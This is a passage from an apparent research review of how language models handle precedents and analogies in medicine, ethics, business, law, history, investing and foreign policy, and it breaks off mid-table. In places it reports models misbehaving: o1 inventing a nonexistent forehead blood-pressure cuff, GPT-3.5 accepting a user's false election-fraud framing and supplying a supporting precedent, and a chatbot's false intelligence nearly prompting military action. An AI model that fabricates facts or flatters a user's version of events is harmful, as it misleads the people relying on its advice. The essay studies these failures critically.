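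### How doctors do on trick questions

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, did include doctors in their study. They wrote 100 questions that prompt a stock response but contain details that make it wrong. One question describes a patient on blood thinners who has the usual signs of bleeding in the brain but has no brain. In others, a patient's test result is near the usual threshold for treatment, but the threshold doesn't apply to that patient. About half of the 100 questions include the option of seeking more information, which is sometimes the right answer.

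Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50%, and OpenAI's o1 with 48%. In a question about measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb, o1 followed the usual routine of rechecking and claimed that a special cuff could take the reading from the forehead. No such cuff exists. The models also tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so asking them again would not have exposed the error.

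The questions misled the physicians too, and on 20 of them at least three of the five answered wrong. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on those 20, about the same as on the whole test, and was right nearly every time on nine of them. It evidently had different weaknesses from the physicians, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the two together.

The 66% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five physicians. The test also had no ordinary versions of the questions, so it doesn't show whether the models could have answered without the twist, although other physicians had agreed that a medical graduate should be able to answer the questions as written. Kim and colleagues made the questions strange on purpose and acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases. They present the test as a way to find weaknesses, not to predict performance in a clinic.

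### Misleading evidence and early answers

Doctors learn about real patients gradually, rather than from finished case descriptions. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models the findings from 1,050 published case reports one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Three other models had marked the point in each case where the evidence first singled out the correct diagnosis.

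In 318 cases, Feng and colleagues added a finding that pointed to a particular wrong diagnosis. A strongly misleading finding lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than a weak one. It drew models towards the wrong diagnosis even when they already had sufficient evidence. Merely reordering the early findings also changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

Entries unrelated to the illness can also mislead a model. In hernia cases in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), deleting the entries about skin and rashes could move a model's diagnosis away from allergies and skin diseases and back towards a hernia. The railway boxcars in Gilovich's invented crisis had a similar effect to these entries.

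Feng and colleagues tested seven models with thinking mode both on and off. All seven were more likely to answer before the evidence was sufficient when it was on, and six of them became less accurate. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered too early in 37% of cases with thinking off and 94% with it on, and its accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 73% to 37%.

This seems to conflict with Bedi and colleagues' results, where the reasoning models held up best. That may be because the questions in that study contained everything a model needed, so it could use its extra reasoning to check each option. A model that reasons at length may settle on a diagnosis too early when it should wait, and an adviser in a developing crisis faces the same risk.

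Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem. When a model waited until the evidence was sufficient, it gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%. These may have been easier cases, but the result fits the idea that models often have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it at the right time.

### Ethical dilemmas with the conflict removed

In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) altered well-known puzzles and medical dilemmas. For instance, a classic dilemma is whether doctors may give a child a blood transfusion against the parents' wishes. If the parents agree to it, a model that still discusses how to overrule them is answering the original dilemma instead of the altered one.

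The models often gave the familiar answer despite the twist, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Mind Matters (2025). Soffer and colleagues ran each question ten times on seven models, so the errors were not one-off slips. But they chose the examples to illustrate the problem, so the results are better evidence that it exists than of how common it is.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies and greatly altered their meaning by changing a few words or even a single letter. Altogether, 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

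| Scenario (original → reworded) | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Took a shortcut in a marathon to win → ran on the course to win | −2.51 → +1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| Set traps for stray cats → for rats | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
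| Helped a man in a wheelchair across a busy intersection → into one | +3.32 → +1.76 | +3.76 → +3.60 |

GPT-4o-mini rated running a marathon honestly as slightly worse than cheating in one. Across all 30 scenarios, the changes moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Centaur is a version of Llama trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Its ratings moved by 1.25, so the extra training made little difference.

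All four models agreed almost perfectly with people on the original wordings. Testing only those wordings would have suggested that the models judge these situations as people do. The instructions warned that surprising words were not mistakes, so the models had no good reason to treat the changes as typing errors.

However, there is no correct size for these shifts. Some rewordings hardly change the ethics, and people's ratings are only a rough standard. On average, people still approved of helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, so some of them probably misread it as the familiar sentence too. The models' prompts also included examples of rated scenarios, which may have encouraged rating by resemblance. All four models are now old, and none was a reasoning model.

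### Same conflict, different storyteller

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran the opposite test. They kept the moral conflict the same and changed how the story was told. They used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The judges were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

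Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is little more than noise, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same post again. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3% of verdicts. Most of the changes were in ambiguous disputes.

How van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the verdict mattered even more. When they varied whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict, and where the instructions appeared, its verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time. Adding a single sentence to say that most people thought the narrator had overreacted also made the models blame the narrator more. Narrators' attempts to justify themselves often backfired.

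Someone asking for advice would not expect the answer to depend on whether they wrote "I" or "she", although a change of viewpoint can matter, because readers reasonably trust a narrator less when the narrator is a party to the dispute. Schröder and colleagues found that models changed their answers too little when the meaning changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models changed their answers too much when the meaning stayed the same. The two studies used different models, so they don't show that any one model makes both mistakes.

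### How far diagnosis resembles historical comparison

A doctor who sees a young smoker with chest pain and thinks of a collapsed lung is reasoning much as American officials did in 1965, when they saw a divided Vietnam and thought of Korea. Both resemblances are real, but they can hide a more important difference. To guard against this, doctors learn to ask how a diagnosis would change if a key finding were absent or different, according to *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026). Neustadt and May recommended a similar test, Alexander's question, to officials.

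But a diagnosis puts a patient in a category with many earlier cases, while Korea was a single war. Doctors can often say how common a disease is and how strongly a finding points to it, and a scan or blood test may confirm or rule it out. George Ball and McGeorge Bundy both listed differences between Vietnam and earlier wars, and Johnson had no test for finding out which list contained the decisive difference.

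Some changes to medical cases are easy to follow because a formula connects them to the answer. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the model MedGemma 27B had to change a case slightly so that the right answer would be different. It raised the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the dose of a blood thinner from 1,500 to 3,000 units. There is no such formula for how much an ally's weakness should reduce the number of troops to send.

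This suggests that models would find historical traps harder than medical ones, and some indirect evidence supports that. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), six models answered open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact were different. GPT-5.5 scored highest overall at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. The models did consistently better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine the consequences.

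A model's training text contains decades of objections to comparisons with Munich and Vietnam, so the model could repeat a sound objection without having checked anything. That would help with a well-known comparison, but not with a new crisis whose decisive difference from past cases nobody has written about yet.

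## Choosing among precedents in business and history

An adviser on business or foreign policy usually has several precedents to choose from, and much of the advice depends on the choice, as it did for the drone maker. Most tests of language models don't require the model to both choose a precedent and apply it. The model either gets a single source to apply or only picks the more similar of two stories. A few recent studies come closer to what an adviser does.

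### Two stories and two problems

In *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, business students and eight language models read and summarised two short stories, then tried to solve a business problem that only one of the stories fitted.

In the radiation story, a cancer doctor aims several beams at a tumour from different angles, as in Gick and Holyoak's puzzle. In the dolphin story, shipwrecked sailors say that dolphins nudged them to safety on an island. Biologists later discover that dolphins nudge swimmers in every direction, and that only the sailors pushed towards land survived to report it. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived.

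In one problem, a coastal factory can no longer afford to bring in supplies by sea, and neither road nor rail alone can carry everything it needs. A solver who applies the radiation story would split the supplies between road and rail so that they come together at the factory.

In the other problem, a company offers its marketing staff a voluntary training course that they can quit at any time. Those who finish report becoming 23% more productive on average, but when the company makes the course compulsory for all employees, productivity falls by 8%. The dolphin story helps here because the people who gained nothing from the course had probably dropped out of the trial. But the wrong story can be tempting because of a surface similarity, such as dolphins and a coastal factory both involving the sea.

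The researchers tested 199 students at a French business school. They told 92 of them that one of the stories could help and gave the other 107 no hint. They also tested eight language models. Three were reasoning models (o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), and the other five were GPT-4, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. Each model attempted each problem 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, for a total of 512 trials.

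With the hint, 9% of students solved the factory problem and 37% solved the training problem, while the reasoning models solved 60% to 100%. The comparison probably favors the models, because the instructions asked for as many solutions as possible and the students had only a few minutes to write theirs. GPT-5 scored each answer by how much of the right causal chain it contained and whether the steps were in the right order, so a longer list of ideas had more chances to include the right one. Its scores agreed with the researchers' earlier coding for 82% of the students' answers and up to 93% of the models'.

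### Precision and recall

A right answer doesn't reveal which story the solver used, if any, so the researchers asked. They then calculated precision, the share of the stories used that were right, and recall, the share of the right stories that were used:

Precision = right stories used ÷ all stories used

Recall = right stories used ÷ (right stories used + right stories missed)

Among the students who had no hint, 48 tried to solve the factory problem, which the radiation story fitted. Three of them said they had used the story (true positives) and 45 did not (false negatives). The other 59 students had the training problem, which the story didn't fit. Four of them used it anyway (false positives) and 55 did not (true negatives).

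Precision = 3 ÷ (3 + 4) = 43%

Recall = 3 ÷ (3 + 45) = 6%

The students almost always missed the radiation story when it would have helped, and more than half of the few who used it were wrong to. An earlier version of the study, *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025), covers only the students and GPT-4 but gives fuller counts.

| Solver and story | Right use | Missed | Wrong use | Rightly ignored | Precision | Recall |
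|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students without hint, radiation | 3 | 45 | 4 | 55 | 43% | 6% |
| Students without hint, dolphins | 13 | 46 | 0 | 48 | 100% | 22% |
| Students with hint, radiation | 12 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 67% | 26% |
| Students with hint, dolphins | 18 | 28 | 6 | 40 | 75% | 39% |
| GPT-4 with hint, radiation | 15 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-4 with hint, dolphins | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

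The published study describes people as having high precision and low recall. The students' recall is low in every row. The evidence for high precision is weaker, because without the hint the students used a story only 20 times, and 16 of those uses were right. With the hint, they used the right story about twice as often, but 12 of their 42 uses were wrong.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases in which the solver either used the right story or ignored the wrong one, is a poor measure here. Students without the hint scored 54% on the radiation story, slightly below the 55% that someone would have scored by never using the story.

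Choosing the right story was also not enough. Twelve students with the hint used the radiation story for the factory problem, but only four students solved it. At least eight therefore found a suitable precedent (matching) but could not turn it into the intended answer (mapping).

### What the hint changed

With the hint, nearly all the models had perfect recall. Without it, recall was near zero for every model except Gemma, which always used the right story, and GPT-4 did not report using either story in any of its 30 runs. The claim in the study's abstract that the models did not miss valid analogies is therefore true only with the hint. An executive who asks a model for advice can't normally tell it that one of two particular stories contains the answer.

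Models with low recall could sometimes still solve the problem. In the earlier version of the study, GPT-4 solved the training problem in 14 of 15 runs without the hint. It had presumably read about survivorship bias many times and did not need the dolphin story. The factory problem is better evidence that a precedent can help, because GPT-4 solved it in only one of 15 runs without the hint and in every run with it.

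GPT-4's perfect recall is less impressive than it seems because, with the hint, it reported using the radiation story in 29 of 30 runs and the dolphin story in all 30, regardless of the problem. A solver that always answers yes has 100% recall, and its precision equals the share of cases in which the story fits, which here was half. GPT-4's results match that pattern almost exactly.

The researchers call this a demand effect, meaning that the model treats the hint as an instruction to use whatever it has been given. The hint mentioned only one useful story, yet GPT-4 nearly always claimed both. Every problem in the experiment also matched at least one story, so the results don't show whether any model would have rejected both when neither fitted.

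The models had just summarised both stories in the same conversation, so they did not have to search for a precedent. The researchers suggest having models retrieve many possible analogies and people choose among them, but a model that can reuse one of two stories it has just read may not find the Rolls-Royce precedent among thousands of business cases.

The reasoning models were more selective. Their precision rose from about zero without the hint to as much as 90% with it, compared with 67% and 75% for the students. The researchers still conclude that people were generally more precise, with Grok 3 mini as the main exception, but on these figures the students had no advantage over the best models.

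All these measures rely on what solvers said they had used, which may not be what shaped their answers. GPT-4 said it had used the irrelevant radiation story in 14 of the 15 hinted runs, but it solved the training problem in all 15, so the story evidently did not stop it from finding the right explanation. Citing an irrelevant story in this way is a milder fault than Kodak's, because Kodak's wrong comparison helped determine what the company did.

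Mistral's published accuracy is also hard to explain. The model reportedly had zero precision and zero recall but was 80% to 100% accurate overall, which the researchers attribute to its ignoring the wrong stories. But each story fitted half of Mistral's trials, so if Mistral never used the right one, its accuracy should have been at most 50%. The researchers may have counted the models' answers differently from the students', which is a reason to treat the models' accuracy scores with caution.

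### Mistakes that follow a structure

The researchers read the hinted answers to find out why models chose the wrong story. In 84 of the 256 hinted trials, about a third, a model had misapplied a story. The researchers sorted 82 of these into surface errors, where the answer relied on a shared feature such as the sea, and structural errors, where it relied on a mistaken account of cause and effect. They could not classify the other two.

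Models without extra reasoning tended to make surface errors, especially on the training problem, where these were up to 80% of all errors. Some proposed "targeted training programs" based on the doctor's targeted beams. In the earlier version of the study, GPT-4 suggested exploring underwater drones to move the factory's goods because of the dolphins. A student made a similar mistake, recommending transport inspired by sea animals.

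Structural errors accounted for between 50% and 100% of the reasoning models' mistakes. In a common one, the model started from the example of the doctor who splits a strong beam into several weaker ones, inferred that one approach does not suit everyone, and concluded that each department should have its own training. The argument is coherent and contains no silly resemblance for a reader to notice, but it leaves out the people who quit the trial.

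This matters to anyone who hopes longer reasoning will correct bad analogies. A manager can easily dismiss underwater drones, but the advice about departments sounds like something a consultant might recommend.

The contrast deserves only limited weight. The 82 errors came from eight models, about ten per model on average, and the more precise models probably contributed fewer, so a figure of 100% could describe a handful of answers. The distinction between the two kinds of error is also unclear. Puranam and colleagues quote an answer in which GPT-4 argues that uniform radiation treatment harms healthy tissue, and that uniform training may likewise be a mistake. They label this a surface error, but the published study classifies a very similar argument from reasoning models as structural.

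The "wrong" answer about departments may also be right. The course taught a marketing method, and the trial included only marketing staff, but the company then required everyone to take it. Productivity could have fallen because people who disliked the course could no longer quit, because the course was of little use outside marketing, or for both reasons. The experiment needed a fixed answer, so the researchers chose survivorship bias in advance. A real adviser should mention both explanations and suggest comparing the results inside and outside marketing.

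The same GPT-4 answer also included the point that people who expected no benefit could opt out of the trial. This comes close to the intended explanation, even though the answer counted as a misapplied analogy.

*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* appeared in February 2026, but its journal had accepted it the previous September, and all eight models are now well behind the best. The students were beginners in strategy, so their results are weak evidence about experienced executives. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The reasoning models' higher precision suggests that newer models would choose better, although their remaining errors might be harder to notice.

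How much precision an adviser needs depends on the decision. The researchers argue that wrong analogies usually harm a firm more than missed ones, because a colleague may still think of a precedent that a manager has overlooked. In an urgent crisis, they would accept more wrong analogies to miss fewer good ones. They would put precision first for a large, irreversible investment.

### Which differences rule out a legal precedent

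Lawyers have a more exact way of rejecting a precedent. They look for a significant distinction, a difference between two cases that is important enough to justify a different outcome. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) turns the search for such distinctions into a test with three tasks.

Suppose a company sues a former employee for passing its secret recipe to a rival. The company won in the precedent, where the employee had signed a confidentiality agreement, but there is no such agreement in the new case.

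1. List the distinctions. The missing agreement is one, because it helped the winner of the precedent and the new company lacks it.
2. Decide whether each side can make something of it. If the new company kept the recipe in a guarded safe, its lawyer can play the difference down, since the safe also shows that the company treated the recipe as a secret. If the company did nothing of the kind, its opponent can stress the difference.
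3. List every significant distinction, meaning those that one side can stress and the other can't play down.

Each case was a list of four facts, with a diagram showing which facts supported which legal points and how strongly, so the models did not have to interpret real judgments. A program applied fixed rules to work out the right answers. Zhang and colleagues gave 253 problems of each kind to six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five of the six were reasoning models.

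The models listed differences very accurately. When given one difference to analyse, they were right 65% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. But they found the full set of significant distinctions in only 11% to 34% of problems.

One missing or extra item made the whole answer wrong, which explains some of the drop but probably not all of it. With four facts in each case, there can be at most eight distinctions. A model that judged each one correctly 92% of the time, with independent errors, would still get all eight right in about half of the problems.

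American officials got stuck at the same point when they compared Vietnam with earlier wars, and they had no diagram showing what each fact was evidence for.

The models also used more reasoning on the problems they got wrong than on those they got right, so longer reasoning is no sign that a model has judged a precedent well. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, since harder problems would both require more reasoning and produce more mistakes.

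### Finding a parallel in history

In the business and law tasks, the models were given the precedents. *Past Meets Present* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) sets a more open task, in which a model reads a description of an event and has to name an earlier event that is a good analogy for it.

The study used 20 events with well-known parallels, such as the COVID-19 pandemic and the 1918 influenza pandemic, and 160 events with no standard parallel. Of those 160, 50 each came from war, politics, and culture and society, and ten came from economics. The main models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, both small or old by current standards.

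For the 160 events there was no answer key, so Li and colleagues devised a score. GPT-4 first summarises each event in four sentences, on its topic, background, process and result. It then rates how alike the two events are on each of these at an abstract level, from 1 to 4. A program separately measures how many words the two sentences share. The score combines the two kinds of likeness:

Score = sum over the four parts of *w* × *A* × max(0.35 − *L*, 0)

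Here *A* is the abstract likeness and *L* is the number of words that appear in both sentences divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring common words such as "the". The weight *w* is 0.5 for topic, 1 for background, and 2 each for process and result. If the sentences share 35% or more of their words, that part scores zero, so a model can't score well by naming the same event again.

If two revolutions score 3 for abstract similarity in process and share 10% of their words, process adds 2 × 3 × (0.35 − 0.10) = 1.5 points to the total. The highest possible total is 7.7, for two events with perfect abstract similarity and no words in common. The methods Li and colleagues tested averaged about 3.2 to 4.2.

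### Does the score measure causal fit?

The score sensibly gives topic the least weight and penalises matches that merely repeat the same countries and people. Li and colleagues found that models often proposed events that shared countries or people with the original event instead of its underlying ideas. Khong saw the same kind of surface retrieval in policymakers.

But the score compares two cases' backgrounds and results separately, without measuring whether one led to the other in the same way. Kodak and Blockbuster would probably score well as a pair because their stories are alike in outline. Their different causes of failure would lower the score only if GPT-4's one-sentence summaries happened to include them.

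The rating instructions also disadvantage distant analogies. GPT-4 has to give the lowest mark to descriptions from completely different fields with no connection, and it can give the top mark only to descriptions that share a topic. The fortress and the tumour could get a low mark, although psychologists have used that pair as a model analogy for more than 40 years.

The score also penalizes shared words heavily. In the example of the two revolutions, raising the overlap from 10% to 20% would reduce the score by 0.6 points, while lowering the abstract likeness from 3 to 2 would reduce it by only 0.5. This penalty can change which method scores higher. For each of the 160 events, a simple program picked the event with the most similar description from a fixed collection. GPT-4 rated these picks as more like the original events than GPT-3.5's own suggestions on all four parts, by 0.2 to 0.4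 points. GPT-3.5 still had a slightly higher total (3.69 against 3.64) because its suggestions shared fewer words with the original events.

Shared wording between a precedent and the current case is a reason to suspect a surface analogy, but it doesn't make the precedent a bad one. The best precedent for a bank run, for example, may well be another bank run.

The weight on results is the biggest problem for someone facing a decision. The result counts for more than a third of the total, but a president in a crisis doesn't know it yet. To fill in that part of the summary, the president would have to assume the result that the precedent was supposed to help predict.

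Li and colleagues checked the score against the judgment of three history students, who ranked four suggested parallels for each of the 20 well-known events. The score's rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with theirs. However, Li and colleagues had chosen the weights and the 35% threshold to maximize agreement with those same rankings, so agreement on new events is likely to be lower. Also, the students judged overall quality, so even a perfect correlation would not show that the score detects causal fit.

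### Well-known parallels

When simply asked for a parallel, GPT-3.5 did better on the famous events, averaging 3.97, than on the others, averaging 3.69. Li and colleagues suspect that it had seen the famous parallels during training. They took those parallels from newspaper articles, essays and academic papers about historical analogies, so the training data probably contained someone's argument for comparing the two events as well as the events themselves.

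The program that matched descriptions could not recall published comparisons, and it scored almost the same on both sets, 3.67 and 3.64. This suggests that the famous events were not inherently easier to match, although 20 events are too few to be sure. In the history students' rankings, too, GPT-3.5's immediate answers compared well with those from more elaborate methods on the famous events but poorly on the rest.

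A parallel the model recalls can still be a good one, since historians may have examined it for decades. But a high score on such parallels is weak evidence of how the model would handle a crisis that began last week.

Li and colleagues also separated proposing precedents from choosing one. They compared each model's final choice with a random pick from its own list of suggestions and with random picks from the full collection of events. Every model's suggestions scored better than random events. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then chose well from their own lists, while Llama 2 7B, the weakest model, suggested reasonable candidates but chose among them little better than chance. Because the score defines which precedent is best, these results are evidence about general likeness, not shared causes.

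A more elaborate method, in which the model criticises and revises its own suggestions, achieved the highest scores in most of the comparisons.

### One riot, two precedents

The choice of precedent also depends on how an event is described. Li and colleagues wrote two accounts of the riot at the United States Capitol on January 6, 2021, when supporters of President Donald Trump broke into the building as Congress was certifying his election defeat. One account described people who felt unheard, were protesting against election fraud and wanted to defend the Constitution. GPT-3.5 compared this to the storming of the Bastille, the Paris fortress that a crowd captured in 1789 at the start of the French Revolution. The other account described a violent attempt to overturn a legitimate election. GPT-3.5 compared this to the Reichstag fire, which burned the German parliament building in 1933.

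The model's analogy for the protesters who toppled statues in 2020 also changed with the emphasis of the account. It suggested the American civil rights movement when the account stressed racial equality, but iconoclasm (the destruction of religious images) and China's Cultural Revolution when the account stressed damage and the erasure of history.

The two accounts of the Capitol riot differ not only in wording but also in their claims about why people were there and whether the election was fair, so it would be too simple to call this a surface error. If those claims were both open questions, a good adviser might reasonably choose different precedents for the two accounts. But there was no fraud on a scale that could have changed the result, so an adviser should have questioned the first account before looking for a precedent. The model seems to have accepted each user's version and found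 a precedent that supported it.

Neither the Reichstag fire nor the storming of the Bastille fits the causes of the Capitol attack well. The most obvious similarities between the Reichstag fire and the Capitol attack are an attack on a parliament building and a threat to democracy. But the Nazis were already in government and used the fire as a pretext to suspend civil liberties and arrest their opponents. The Capitol rioters were trying to keep a defeated president in office, and their attack did not give him new powers. The storming of the Bastille also involved a crowd and a symbolic building, but that crowd was rising against a king, not supporting a sitting head of government.

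GPT-3.5 chose the Pentagon Papers as the precedent for Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of American surveillance secrets, whether the account called him a defender of privacy or a traitor. The Pentagon Papers were a secret history of the Vietnam War that a former official gave to newspapers in 1971, and people disagree about that leak in much the same way. Choosing the same precedent therefore doesn't guarantee the same advice, since one user could take it as a reason to protect Snowden and another as a reason to prosecute him.

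These are hand-picked examples from one old model, and Li and colleagues don't report how often a new description changed the precedent. But the examples do show how an official who already favours a policy could get a supporting precedent without asking for one, just by describing the crisis in the terms their own side usually uses.

### Similar news or similar conditions

Investors looking for a past market like today's face a version of the same choice. They can look for a time when the news sounded similar or when the economy was in a similar state. *History Rhymes* (Khanna, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches, although its forecasts came from a simple statistical classifier, not a language model.

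Khanna and colleagues built a system that found the five earlier trading days most similar to the current one and used the news from those days to predict whether a share price would open higher the next morning. One version matched days only on the wording of the news. The other also matched them on inflation, unemployment, economic growth and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. They trained both versions on the American stock market from 2007 to 2023, then tested them on Apple and Exxon Mobil shares in 2024.

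One measure of success was the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by how much returns vary. A negative figure means a loss. In the earlier period, both versions scored 1.55. On Apple shares in 2024, matching on news alone scored −1.63, while adding economic conditions raised this to 0.95. The version with economic conditions also scored 0.61 on Exxon, and was the only method in the study to make a profit on either share.

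This pattern fits the idea that similar headlines are a poor guide once conditions change, but two stocks over one year are very little evidence. With one year of daily returns, luck alone can easily move a Sharpe ratio by 1 in either direction, so neither profit is clearly different from zero. The successful version was right on only 47% of its Apple trades and made a profit because its average gain was larger than its average loss.

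Two periods can match on economic conditions even when the causes of those conditions differ. Unemployment and inflation can be at the same levels in one year because of a surge in demand and in another because of a shortage of oil. Economic indicators also change slowly, so many of the days most similar to early 2024 may have been in 2023. In that case, the system would have benefited more from recent experience than from any distant precedent.

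## Models advising on foreign policy and investment

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. Min (2025), in *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, quotes one of his typical questions, "What have others done?" He was asking for precedents, which help Sweden only if the other governments' problems had the same causes as its own. Kristersson's press secretary said the prime minister used the chatbots as a sounding board and gave them nothing security-sensitive.

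British ministers have differed in how they use chatbots. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why British businesses were slow to adopt AI. His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, use chatbots outside work but avoid them for ministerial business, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026).

The American military uses language models on a much larger scale. Its platform GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, had 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, out of a workforce of 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Much of that use is probably for routine work in personnel, logistics and contracting.

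According to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), the military began planning a response to a false intelligence report in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026) reports that an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, and that officials found the error shortly before American forces were due to act. The reported mistake was a false fact, not a bad comparison, but it shows that a chatbot's answer can influence military planning before anyone checks it.

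Around half of British and American adults said they used language models for financial guidance, according to surveys by Lloyds Banking Group and J.D. Power cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). That may already be more than the share who consult a human financial adviser. In the paper's own survey of Americans, ChatGPT was the model people used most often for such advice.

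This evidence shows that people consult models, but not what precedents the models give them. No study appears to have measured how often real advice to officials or investors rests on a surface analogy. Most of the research records what a model recommends but not any comparison behind the recommendation.

### When "Actor A" becomes France

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worked with the company Scale AI to test eight models on 400 invented decisions about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* gave the model two or three options in each scenario. The researchers first wrote the scenarios about "Actor A" and "Actor B", then swapped in the names of real countries, which produced 66,473 answers in all.

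The advice depended heavily on the model. Given a choice between using force and not escalating, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a small Llama 3.1 model about 45%. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, also found that Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 favoured escalation, while GPT, Mistral and a larger Llama did not. These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

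All eight models also recommended escalation more often to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes this to the training data.

A country's name carries information, so a model can reasonably change its advice when only the name changes, even though this looks like a failed surface-change test. Suppose Actor B has seized one of Actor A's cargo ships. If Actor A is France, it has a navy that might retake the ship, whereas Switzerland has no navy. A good adviser would also take such facts into account.

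Military strength is a poor explanation for the pattern CSIS found. All five countries have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council, and Russia and China have larger armed forces than Britain or France. Alliances are a more plausible explanation, since the United States, Britain and France could hope for help from other NATO members.

Other explanations have less to do with the merits of the case. The training text describes many Western interventions, so a model may be predicting what Britain would do instead of advising what it should do. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and helping Russia escalate may seem more harmful than helping Britain escalate. Or the country's name may lead the model to draw on a particular precedent, such as the Falklands War of 1982, in which Britain sent a fleet to retake islands that Argentina had invaded.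 Only this last explanation involves a surface analogy.

CSIS's results can't distinguish between these explanations because the models only chose from a list of options. Describing each country's forces, weapons and allies in the scenario would help, since the country's name would then add much less information.

Vocabulary can also affect a model's advice. People typically gamble more to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and the models in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) did the same. But the effect was weaker in scenarios about border disputes and diplomacy than in civilian ones, and the models chose to escalate in only one of more than 700 decisions. The paper suggests that words like "crisis" and "diplomacy" lead a model to act like a responsible statesman. That would be a surface effect, although caution is also sensible when losing the gamble could mean war.

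An earlier simulation produced very different results. Models chose from 27 actions during a fictional 14-day crisis, and according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all of them escalated at first and none de-escalated later. The two exercises used different models, scenarios and lists of options, so neither result is a general measure of how readily language models escalate conflicts.

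### War games with experts and students

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts in a wargame. The experts formed 21 teams and played advisers to the American president during a stand-off between a US aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The models simulated whole teams playing the same game.

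The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 13 of them, and GPT-4 showed none for eight. These counts may overstate the agreement, because 21 human teams are too few to reveal small differences.

In one comparison, Lamparth and colleagues added the president's three priorities to the briefing: protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. GPT-3.5 then fired on Chinese vessels more often. It may have given most weight to protecting American lives, even though avoiding escalation called for firing less often.

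The simulated team members rarely disagreed, and Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as "farcical harmony". Telling the model that the players had to reach agreement through discussion did not help. Making the players all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference either. During the debate over Vietnam, George Ball argued against the comparison with Korea, but a model that simulates a team of advisers may not produce that kind of dissent.

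A more recent study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared six models with graduate students who had taken part in four crisis exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models received the same briefings and options as the students. Each group of students represented one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action in each round.

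| Share of choices that matched the students' | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
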